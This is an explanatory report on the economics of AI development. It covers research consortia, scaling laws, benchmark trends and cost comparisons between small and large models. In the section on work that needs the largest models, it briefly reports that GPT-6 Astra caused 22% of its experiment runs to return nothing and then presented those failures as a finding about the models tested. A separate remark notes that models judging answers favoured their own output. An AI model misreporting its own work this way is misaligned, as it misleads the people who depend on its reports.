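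The best evidence that Sematech was useful is that its members kept funding it after the subsidy ended in 1996, and paid more than they had before. But LSI Logic, Micron and Harris had left by early 1993, complaining that Sematech had shifted away from improving chip production and toward grants for equipment suppliers.

Small firms also complained about the dues, which were 1% of chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with $50 million of sales would have paid 2%, while one with $3 billion would have paid 0.5%. Executives at smaller companies said they couldn't spare their best engineers for a year or more, either.

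### Japan's research consortia

Sematech was a single consortium, so its results could have depended on its managers or on timing. *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (Branstetter and Sakakibara) studied about 145 consortia that the Japanese government sponsored between 1980 and 1992. The government paid part of the cost and encouraged members to share all their results. Members still sold their own products, though many consortia brought together firms that did not compete directly.

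Branstetter and Sakakibara counted patents in each consortium's target technologies before, during and after the project, and compared members with similar firms that had not joined. In their strictest comparison, members' US patents rose by about 5%. Simpler comparisons showed much larger gains, probably because the government chose strong firms and promising fields.

Consortia did better when they concentrated on basic research and when their members worked on similar technologies. In one version of the analysis, consortia whose members were technologically closer by a typical amount had roughly 14% more US patents in the target field. Those whose members' products overlapped more, again by a typical amount, had about 8% fewer, but this result disappeared in stricter tests. Having a central laboratory or a larger budget made no clear difference, although the budget data were poor.

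Japanese companies often protected their own interests inside these projects. Many consortia owned the patents that came directly from the joint research. Members' extra patenting leveled off toward the end of a typical project and then rose sharply, which suggests that some firms delayed patenting useful discoveries until they could own the patents themselves. Companies also told the researchers that they often ran a parallel program of their own when a technology looked commercially promising. Sharing therefore gave companies a new reason to duplicate the most valuable work.

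*Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1998) found that firms which joined consortia often spent more on research and were more productive at it. Japanese consortia therefore seem to have produced somewhat more results from more spending, while Sematech probably produced similar results for less. Lifetime employment may explain part of the benefit in Japan. Engineers rarely took ideas to a new employer, so consortia gave companies knowledge they would otherwise have missed. AI researchers change jobs much more often, so a consortium has less to add.

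### The race to read the human genome

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a public effort to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost about $3 billion. Laboratories in several countries divided the work, and in 1996 they agreed to release new sequence data without restrictions within 24 hours. They competed for grants and prestige but had no genome product to sell.

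In 1998, the biologist Craig Venter and a company that made sequencing machines set up Celera, a private rival to the public Human Genome Project. Celera planned to sequence the human genome in three years for about $300 million and sell access to its database. The public project then moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003 and decided to release a rough draft first. Both groups announced drafts in June 2000, and the public project finished in April 2003.

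The public project and Celera read much of the same DNA, so this is a clear case of duplication. The duplication probably also brought the result forward, though some of the acceleration would have happened anyway because both groups used a new generation of faster machines. Comparing their budgets is not a fair test of public and private efficiency, because the public project's $3 billion also paid for genetic maps, new methods and work on other species, and Celera combined the public project's data with its own.

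Secrecy also did harm after the race. Celera restricted the use of its data on some genes until the public project sequenced the same genes. The economist Heidi Williams found that these genes later had about 20–30% less scientific research and product development than genes whose sequences had been public from the beginning. Open data thus led to more use of the discovery, and Celera's entry probably made the discovery happen sooner, but a single closed project would have had neither advantage.

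### A shared machine at CERN

The member states of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, share its costs according to national income. Physicists from many countries use its main accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, which is 27 kilometers around. The members don't sell competing products based on the results. By sharing costs, they gained a machine that none of them had built alone. The United States tried to build a larger collider mostly by itself, but Congress canceled it in 1993 after the country had spent about $2 billion.

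CERN kept some duplication. Two large teams designed separate detectors, ATLAS and CMS, to look for many of the same particles. In July 2012, both reported a new particle, which physicists later confirmed was a Higgs boson. The second detector made the discovery much more convincing, because an error in one team's equipment or analysis was unlikely to appear in the other's.

A shared data center would not save money the way the collider does. The collider's beams can supply both detectors at once, but a chip that is running one lab's experiment can't run another's. Labs that pooled their chips would save money only if they ran fewer experiments or left fewer chips idle. A very large training run is more like the collider, because several labs could use the finished model without repeating the run.

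### Where pooling worked

In the successful cases, participants pooled something each could use in its own work, such as tests of manufacturing equipment, basic research, DNA sequences or an accelerator. None of these efforts required companies to sell a joint product. Direct competitors could also cooperate. Sematech's members worked together on manufacturing problems they all faced and kept chip design to themselves.

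AI labs have similar technologies, which was an advantage in Japan, but they also have similar products, which may have been a disadvantage there. They would find it easier to share methods for cleaning data or tests of new chips than a training method that gives one of them a better model. But the most valuable secrets may also account for much of the duplicated work.

Labs could lose much of the saving from sharing if they also ran private programs in parallel. In the earlier illustration, five labs saved 35% of their development compute because one lab did the common half of exploration for all of them. If each of the other four privately repeated half of that work, the saving would drop to about 18%.

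Reliable funding mattered as well. Sematech charged its members compulsory dues and required two years' notice before they could leave, and CERN's member states pay agreed contributions. If AI labs shared results without a similar funding commitment, each could cut its own research and wait for the others' results.

Sematech also pooled only a small part of its industry's research. Its $200 million budget was about 6% of what the 71 firms in Irwin and Klenow's sample spent on research in 1991, and members still did most of their research alone. Its record is therefore much stronger evidence for pooling a few common tasks than for merging whole research programs.

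## What does ten times more compute buy?

Labs that pooled their chips could train a larger model than any of them could train alone. Their gain would depend on how much models improve with more compute. Ten times as much compute makes a model only a little better at predicting text. But a slightly more accurate model can finish much longer tasks, and since 2024 labs have found uses for compute that the early scaling formulas don't cover.

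### The scaling law of 2022

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its size, data or compute. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. No model's loss can fall below E, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms make up the reducible loss. A/Nᵃ shrinks as the model grows, and B/Dᵇ shrinks as the training data grows.

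Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed budget must choose between a larger model and more data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows how to derive the best choice by replacing D with C/(6N), where C is total compute, and finding the N that gives the lowest loss. N should grow in proportion to C^(b/(a+b)) and D in proportion to C^(a/(a+b)). Both parts of the reducible loss then fall in proportion to C^(−ab/(a+b)).

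With the exponents in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a developer with ten times the compute should train a model with about 2.8 times as many parameters on about 3.5 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their results by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a version for compute that is already well divided:

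loss = 1.7 + 1,070/C^0.155

Ten times the compute divides the reducible loss by 10^0.155, or about 1.43, which is a cut of 30%. Loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, so it also converts into a typical probability:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
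| 10²³ | 0.291 | 1.991 | 13.7% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.204 | 1.904 | 14.9% |
| 10²⁵ | 0.143 | 1.843 | 15.8% |
| 10²⁶ | 0.100 | 1.800 | 16.5% |

Even with unlimited compute, the typical probability would only reach 18.3%. Each equal reduction in loss also takes a much larger increase in compute than the one before. A tenfold increase, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, lowers the loss by 0.061. Lowering it by another 0.061 requires multiplying compute by 37, and a third reduction of that size requires multiplying it again by almost 8,000. A fourth is impossible because less than 0.061 of reducible loss remains.

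These figures are least reliable for the largest models. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula fits Hoffmann and colleagues' own data well but becomes less accurate as compute rises further above the range used to fit it. The formula also minimizes loss for a given training budget without counting the cost of running the model. A company that expects many users often trains a smaller model on far more data than the formula's optimum, because the smaller model is cheaper to run.

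### What reasoning added

The formula covers only the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. Labs now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning and on inference for models that reason at length before answering.

DeepSeek's models give an idea of how much reasoning training can add. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024. DeepSeek then added reasoning training to the same base model, and the resulting model, R1, scored 139.7 less than four weeks later. According to Epoch AI, the best models without such training had been gaining about 6 points a year. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier has gained 14 points a year.

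OpenAI's models show the same pattern. GPT-4.5, the company's last big model without reasoning training, scored 137.6. GPT-5, released less than six months later, scored 150, although its final training run used less compute.

The faster progress may not extend to every kind of work. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best.

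Inference compute can also improve results by letting a model try a problem repeatedly. If a model solves a problem on 20% of independent attempts and a program can recognize a correct answer, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 89% of the time. Benchmarks show smaller gains because they include some problems that the model almost never solves. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that extra inference compute has so far brought sharply diminishing returns in the length of task a model can finish.

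### Small errors and long tasks

Falling returns in loss don't necessarily mean falling returns in use. Suppose that a task has n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole task. The model then finishes with probability pⁿ. It finishes half the time when

n = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

At p = 0.99, n is 69 steps. At p = 0.999, it is about 690. The second model scores less than one percentage point higher on a test of single steps, but it can finish tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

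They tested this with a simple exercise. Each model received a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On every turn, it got one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. The models needed no outside knowledge and no plan of their own.

All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But by the 15th turn, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs. At a steady 99% accuracy, it would not have reached that point until the 69th turn. Larger models completed many more turns than small ones before making a mistake, and the benefit of size did not appear to shrink as models grew, although Sinha and colleagues tested too few model sizes to derive a scaling law.

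The models did worse than the formula predicts partly because their accuracy fell as the task went on. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into a model's history, it made more mistakes on later turns. Making the model larger didn't solve this, but reasoning did. When the researchers gave the models many words at once, DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning failed within four steps, while R1 completed more than 100. GPT-5 completed over 2,100, compared with 432 for the next best model.

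The step formula can be combined with the scaling law, if a model's error rate per step falls in proportion to its reducible loss. Fogelson and colleagues use a similar approximation and find that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times the compute. Starting from a 1% error rate, the results are:

| Training compute | Error rate per step | Steps finished half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.00% | 69 |
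| 10× | 0.70% | 99 |
| 100× | 0.49% | 141 |
| 1,000× | 0.34% | 202 |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds more steps than the one before, but each step also costs more. If the first model cost $10 million, the next 30 steps would cost $90 million, or $3 million each, and the 42 after that about $21 million each. The lab pays for training once, however many customers use the model, so the investment pays off only if longer tasks are worth much more or enough customers need them.

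### Could small budgets catch up?

Gundlach and colleagues forecast that models with small training budgets will eventually perform almost as well as the best. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a frontier lab that starts at $1,000 and raises its spending about 3.6-fold each year. For both, chips improve 1.4-fold a year, and better algorithms make compute 2.8 times as effective each year. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows about fourfold a year and the frontier lab's 14-fold.

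In their formula, the gap in loss grows for a little over three years and reaches 0.20. It then shrinks to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after 20, because the frontier lab has almost no reducible loss left. By year 20, the frontier lab would be spending about $113 trillion on one model, roughly the world's annual output. Spending can't grow that fast for that long, but if it slowed earlier, the small developer would catch up sooner.

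Their evidence from real models was mixed. The best model costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had moved closer to the best model overall on a test of general knowledge. But when they compared models by number of parameters, the gap seemed constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

A year later, Fogelson and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the first paper, showed that the forecast depends on how performance is measured. Suppose a small model gets 1% of steps wrong and a frontier model gets 0.1% wrong. The small model completes a five-step task 95.1% of the time, and the frontier model 99.5%. If better methods then cut both error rates to a tenth, the success rates become 99.5% and 99.95%, and the difference almost disappears. But the length of task that each can finish half the time rises from 69 to 693 steps for the small model and from 693 to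 6,931 for the frontier model, so the frontier model's lead in steps grows tenfold.

Any score with a maximum eventually converges, because both models approach the same ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues proved that, under some conditions on how smoothly it grows, a score without a maximum converges only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is compute. That function rises by the same small amount each time a developer squares its compute. Task length grows far faster than log(log C).

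The Epoch Capabilities Index has no fixed maximum, and Google's Gemma models provide a rough test because the largest has stayed about the same size:

| Model | Released | Score | Best score at the time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 122.4 | 130.0 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 130.8 | 142.7 | 12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 142.4 | 158.6 | 16 |

The small models gained 20 points in less than two years, but the gap doubled. The delay hasn't clearly shrunk either, since Gemma 4 31B only matched the score OpenAI's o1 had reached more than 15 months earlier. One family of models isn't enough for a firm conclusion, and parameter count is a poor measure of a training budget. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, a Chinese model with slightly more parameters, scored 145.0 two weeks after Gemma 4. Still, these scores show no sign of converging so far.

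Secrecy could delay convergence further. Both papers assume that every developer benefits from better algorithms, but frontier labs keep many of theirs private. Gundlach and colleagues were also unsure whether their forecast applied to reinforcement learning, because a model that learns from its own attempts is not limited to imitating human text.

### Hooker's case against relying on scale

Sara Hooker, who used to lead the research group Cohere Labs, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the link between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Her examples include Llama-3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, which outperforms BLOOM 176B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hooker found the same trend in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard. Hooker also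 argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, not performance on particular tasks.

Llama 3-8B also scores higher than Falcon-180B on the Epoch index, at 116.3 to 111.7, although their 90% intervals overlap. But a model can have few parameters and still take a lot of compute to train. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than Chinchilla took with almost nine times as many parameters. The smaller models in Hooker's examples are also newer, so they benefited from later methods.

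Comparing models of the same generation gives a better idea of what size adds. Meta released three Llama 3.1 models on the same day in July 2024. The version with 8 billion parameters scored 115.4, the one with 70 billion 125.5 and the one with 405 billion 129.0. If all three were trained on the same amount of text, compute rose in proportion to size, and a tenfold increase added about 11 points between the two smaller models and 5 between the two larger ones. The larger models might have gained more if they had also been trained on more data. Hooker is right that a newer small model can outperform a bigger one, but developers would still usually get a better result by applying the new methods to a bigger model.

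### The frontier in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a software task takes a skilled human when the model fails at it half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. On METR's original set of tasks, it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks with checkable answers.

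The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Hours are also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and found that AI models had much less trouble going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

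Models also improve less on work that is hard to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index also rose faster. Epoch AI's trend line projected a score of about 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, about five months ahead of the trend, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. In a separate test on Epoch AI's own work, neither model met the company's standard for an employee, so a record score doesn't guarantee good results in an ordinary job.

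Fable 5.2 also used a lot of inference compute. It took first place on a different set of benchmarks too, where it produced 275 million tokens, almost four times as many as the median model (O’Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). Each task took 45 minutes and cost $26.54 on average.

These results are evidence against any claim that progress at the frontier has stalled. They are consistent with Hooker's doubt that compute alone explains the progress, and with the later version of the convergence forecast, in which frontier labs keep their lead on measures without a ceiling.

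### How much of this comes from scale?

More training compute alone can't explain the growth in time horizons if the scaling law and the step formula are even roughly right. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that compute for the largest models has grown fivefold a year, which would make the tasks models can complete about 28% longer each year. Adding their estimate for better algorithms raises the figure to about 50%, whereas METR's time horizon grows tenfold a year. The calculation is crude, since real models can correct their mistakes, but the difference is too large for a small error in the exponent to explain. Reasoning training, more inference compute and better software for running AI agents probably account for much of the difference.

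Scale explains more of the rise in the Epoch index. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 5 to 11 points, fivefold annual growth would add about 3 to 8 points a year, compared with the 14 a year that frontier models have gained. The lower half of that range is more likely, because frontier models gained only 6 points a year before reasoning models were introduced, and some of that gain came from better methods.

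The latest acceleration probably has a cause other than compute growth. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the change. Outsiders can't fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Davidson, in *Updates from METR report* (2026), points out that compute growth did not speed up over the same period, but growth in the supply of research labor did.

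Labs still need compute to find better methods, both for experiments and for running AI systems that do research. Davidson adds that some new algorithms may only work at a large scale, so a lab that stopped building bigger models might miss them.

Sharing methods has one advantage over pooling chips, which is that every lab can use the same method at once. If five equal labs put all their chips into one training run, it would have five times the compute that each could use alone, or about one year's growth at the historical rate. The scaling law predicts that this would reduce the reducible loss by 22%. If one lab instead shared a method that made training five times as efficient, all five could get the same improvement and keep their own chips.

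## For which everyday tasks is a smaller model enough?

A bigger model helps most when a task has many steps and one mistake can ruin it. Much office work takes fewer steps, and a person often checks the result, so a smaller model may do it nearly as well with far less compute. Most frontier labs don't publish the size of their models, so researchers compare them by estimated training compute or by price, neither of which measures size exactly.

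### Experiments with professionals

The most direct evidence comes from two experiments that randomly assigned models to workers. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) gave 300 professional translators either one of 13 language models or no AI. They completed 1,800 tasks, and other professionals graded the results on a seven-point scale. On average, translators without AI took ten minutes per task, and those with any model took just under seven.

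Each tenfold increase in training compute cut translators' time by 12.3%, raised their grades by a quarter of a point and raised their earnings per minute, including bonuses for good work, by 16.1%. But the smaller models provided much of the benefit. Merali estimates that a model trained with about 10²³ FLOP would save translators 55% as much time as the largest model in the study, which took roughly a hundred times as much compute to train. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would save them 73% as much.

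The benefit of a larger model also depended on the worker. Translators who had been slow on a first task without AI saved 21.1% of their time for each tenfold increase in compute, while the faster ones saved only 4.9%. An employer with fast translators would therefore gain little from paying for a larger model.

A second experiment tested longer tasks, which took about 26 minutes each. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and again used 13 models. Having any model made a large difference. In the raw data, workers with AI earned $1.47 per minute in base pay and those without it earned $0.98. (The paper's headline gain of 81% comes from an adjusted comparison with a lower starting point.)

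Using a bigger model made much less difference. A tenfold increase in training compute cut task time by about 6%, but the estimate is so uncertain that the true effect could be anything from a 16% reduction to a 6% increase. Merali also reports that task time fell by 8% for each year newer the model was. That figure treats workers without AI as if they had used a model from November 2022, so it partly measures the benefit of having any model.

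When models did the analytical tasks alone, each tenfold increase in compute raised the average quality grade by half a point, and the best models scored above 6 out of 7. When people used the same models, the average grade stayed near 4.3 regardless of the model's size, because workers improved the weak models' drafts but made the strong models' drafts worse.Worsening the strong drafts cost them money, since a grade of 5 would have doubled their pay.

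Whether a small model is enough therefore depends on whether someone will rewrite its answer. If so, a large model may add nothing to the final quality, but it keeps its advantage when the answer goes straight to a customer. The experiment is weaker evidence about agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions with software tools, because participants used ordinary chatbots with little tool access.

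### What fifty times the price buys

The models in both experiments are now old, but more recent comparisons of price and performance are available. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) compares Meta's smallest model with its larger Muse Wonder on an index that combines many tests:

| Model | Index score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | 44 | $6.95 |
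| Muse Ember | 36 | $0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36 | $0.41 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33 | $0.60 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28 | $0.58 |

Wonder scores eight points higher than Ember but costs about 50 times as much. Ember and Haiku have the same price per token, but Haiku costs almost three times as much per task, presumably because it uses more tokens.

The average also hides large differences between tasks. Ember and Wonder both scored 68.1% on a test of automating work. Ember's main weakness was knowledge: it answered 21.1% of factual questions correctly, compared with 50.5% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, although it declined to answer 64% of them instead of guessing. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) recommends Ember for tool calls, parts of coding jobs, extracting information, reading long documents and deciding where to send a request. In most of these tasks,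 the model can find the facts it needs in the material it receives.

Mid-priced models can also match the most expensive ones on some longer tasks. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* includes a test of tasks that take several hours in investment banking, law and consulting. Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5%, its more expensive Opus 5.5 scored 73.5%, and Fable 5.1, from its most expensive line, scored 68.6%. The margins of error are about five points, so Sonnet and Opus are effectively tied.

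### When a cheap failure is expensive

A price per attempt leaves out what happens when the model gets something wrong. Let c be the cost of an attempt, k the cost of checking it, p the chance of success and r the cost of repairing a failure. The expected cost of a finished task is

c + k + (1 − p) × r

If both models' work takes equally long to check, the cheaper model is the better choice only if it saves more money per attempt than r times the difference in success rates.

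Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon released in December 2026, completed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85% at ten times the cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). If Opus costs $1 per task, Ergo saves 90 cents on each attempt but fails 20 percentage points more often. Ergo is then cheaper overall only if fixing a failed task costs less than $4.50, which pays for three minutes of work by a programmer who costs $90 an hour. If the tasks were bigger and Opus cost $20 per task, the limit would be $90, or an hour of the programmer's time.

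Checking can affect the total cost even more than repair. If a programmer spends ten minutes reviewing every result, the review costs $15, and the choice between a $1 model and a 10-cent model hardly changes the total. If Ergo's code took one minute longer to review, the extra $1.50 would cancel the saving. Small models are most attractive when a program can check the answer or when an occasional mistake does no harm.

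Signal65, a technology research firm, made a similar comparison for office work. It found that $100 bought 41 correct tasks from Fable 5.1, 74 from Opus 5, 191 from the open-weight GLM-5.2 on rented hardware, and 1,295 from Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. Signal65 describes the premium for the top model as the price of avoiding the last seven failures in every hundred tasks. If those seven failures are the difference between Fable and Qwen, avoiding each one costs roughly $30, which would be worth paying for a tax return but not for sorting newsletters.

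### Sending each request to the right model

A company can use different models for different tasks. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues that agents usually send every request to one large general model even though most requests are fairly simple. An agent that books a trip, for example, may need a model to read a date from an email, fill in a form and choose between two flights. The paper argues that small models should handle most such work and outlines how to convert existing agents. A developer can generally do this by recording an agent's requests, grouping the ones that recur and training a small model for each group. This is a position paper, though, so it is weaker evidence than a trial in which companies made the switch.

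A router is a program, often a small model itself, that estimates how hard a request is and sends it to a cheap or an expensive model. Developers can train a router on past requests that both models have answered, so that it learns which kinds of request the cheap model gets wrong.

Suppose a company has 100 requests and its costs match those of the two Muse models. Sending everything to Wonder would cost $695. If a router sends 80 easy requests to Ember and 20 hard ones to Wonder, the bill falls to about $150. But the router will sometimes misjudge a request, and if each mistake leads to a failure that costs $50 to fix, 11 mistakes would cancel the saving. The 20 hard requests also account for 93% of the new bill, so an even cheaper small model would barely reduce it.

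A cascade tries the cheap model first and uses the expensive one only if the answer fails a check. Suppose again that Opus costs $1 per task and Ergo 10 cents, that an automatic test catches every failure, and that Opus can do everything Ergo can. Ergo completes 65 of 100 tasks. Opus tries the other 35 and completes 20. Together they complete 85 tasks, as many as Opus would alone, for $45 instead of $100.

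The quality of the cascade's results depends on how many failures its check catches. If the test misses one failure in ten, the company gets about five bad results per 100 tasks, compared with 1.5 from Opus alone. The cascade still saves about $58, so it is worth using only if an unnoticed error costs less than about $17, not counting the cost of repairing the failures the test catches. Using a model to judge the answers may also be unreliable. In tests by Epoch AI, models preferred their own output to better work by people.

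Routing could save a lot of compute across the industry. Suppose that half of a lab's inference compute goes to requests that a model using a tenth of the compute could answer equally well. Moving those requests to the smaller model would cut the lab's inference compute by 45%. If the lab divided its compute evenly between inference and development, as OpenAI did in 2025, its total would fall by about 22%, slightly more than the 18% OpenAI would save in the earlier illustration, in which five labs shared half of their exploration. A lab can also route requests without its rivals' help. However, nobody has measured how much inference compute goes to such requests or how much exploration labs could share, and labs may already route many requests internally.

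### Work that needs the largest models

Some tasks are too difficult for small models even when the instructions are clear. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports a test by Mercor, which sells expert-made tests and training data to AI developers. Twelve licensed accountants worked through four scenarios for closing a company's books at the end of a month. They had to find figures in a large set of files, and missing one number could ruin much of the result. The accountants scored 37% on average, and most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes.

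Some budget and open-weight models still scored below the accountants. A cheaper model would make little sense here, because Opus cost 21 cents per requirement met, compared with $10.35 for the accountants. The test favored AI, since Mercor's experts had originally designed the tasks to be full of traps, and the accountants could not ask colleagues for help. It also left out much of an accountant's job, such as talking to clients.

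On less structured work, even the largest models often fail. Epoch AI tested models on jobs that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded them by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models met 65% of the requirements in October, but that none of their work was good enough for Epoch AI to accept without changes. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

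The company repeated the test with newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the contractor standard in analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two nearly tie on Epoch AI's index. The sample is small and comes from one research organization, but the tasks are real jobs, judged by people who can recognize good work.

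A stronger model can be worth its price even on tasks where it usually fails. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video editing, to a standard that a client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a success rate of 15.8% for Fable 5 and 8.3% for Opus 4.8. If checking each attempt costs a client $20, the client spends about $127 on checking per acceptable project with Fable and $241 with Opus. A smaller model with a still lower success rate could cost more in total, even if it were free to run.

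These cases support the argument for continuing to build larger models. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) expects the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come mainly from fields where the best models earn a high return, not from the whole economy. Its benchmark covers eleven fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology and finance, and the best model scored only 12% when the benchmark came out. Yet *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) says that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks.

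### What users choose

Most buyers do not use the most capable model available. Demirer and colleagues found that in December 2025, models at the 90th percentile of use on OpenRouter scored about 0.6 on their capability scale, while the best model scored above 0.7. Models used for programming had the highest average score, 0.51, followed by those used for science, at 0.47. The average was 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation.

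Those lower scores are still high by earlier standards. GPT-4 scored 0.24 on the same scale, so the average model people used for translation in late 2025 was better than the frontier models of two years earlier. This may be why translation buyers were content with modest models, even though the translators in Merali's study gained from larger ones.

The price buyers pay for a model is a poor guide to how serious a mistake would be. People who used AI to improve websites' search rankings paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens, while legal users paid $0.16. Many companies also don't match models to tasks. Most Azure customers that used several models in mid-2025 still relied on one for more than 90% of their usage.

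Some buyers pay more than they need to. MIT Sloan describes a study in which Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue searched OpenRouter traffic from May to September 2025 for cases where people used a closed model although an open one was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. Moving that demand to the open models would have cut average prices by more than 70%. Across the whole market, the saving would have been about $25 billion in 2025, but that total is highly uncertain because OpenRouter handles only about 1% of spending on inference.

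The estimate also reflects prices more than compute. Open-weight models are cheap partly because many companies, sometimes more than 20, compete to host the same model. A closed model can cost ten times as much without using ten times the compute, and the difference is then mostly profit for its developer. Some buyers may still find a closed model's reliability or security worth the higher price.

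OpenRouter's users have since moved toward open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues summarize the open share as below 30%, but in their weekly figures it rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. By June 2026, open-weight models accounted for 69.1% of classifiable tokens, according to Tunguz, an investor who writes about the AI market. Large companies may not have shifted as much, since OpenRouter attracts people who like to switch models.

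### Small models still need large ones

Defenders of large models can reply that small ones are good partly because large ones exist. Developers often train small models through distillation, so a customer who uses only a small model may still benefit from the compute used to train a large one. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called Qwen3.8-27B "truly astonishing" after comparing it with models of 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. Its low running cost doesn't include the cost of any larger models its developer learned from.

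Building some large models makes sense because their cost can be spread across many smaller ones. If a large model costs $2 billion to develop and the small models derived from it answer a trillion requests, its development adds only 0.2 cents to each request. But this doesn't justify using the large model for simple requests, or show that five labs each need to build their own.

### Which model for which task?

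Signal65's results also varied by occupation. Fable 5.1 had its biggest lead in IT work, where the model had to use several tools in sequence. The lead was smaller in jobs that mostly involved looking things up, and GLM-5.2 gave the most correct work per dollar for a help desk with well-organized information. Mowshowitz (2026), writing from experience in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, similarly considers Fable 5.2 no better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but worth using for difficult, complex or long tasks. Fable 5.2's tokens cost 80 times as much as Muse Ember's.

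| Type of task | Sensible choice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting messages, extracting data, simple tool calls | Small model | The facts are in the input, and software can check much of the output |
| Drafts that a person will rewrite | Small or mid-sized model | The person largely determines the final quality |
| Factual questions with no documents supplied | Larger model, or a small one with search | Small models know less |
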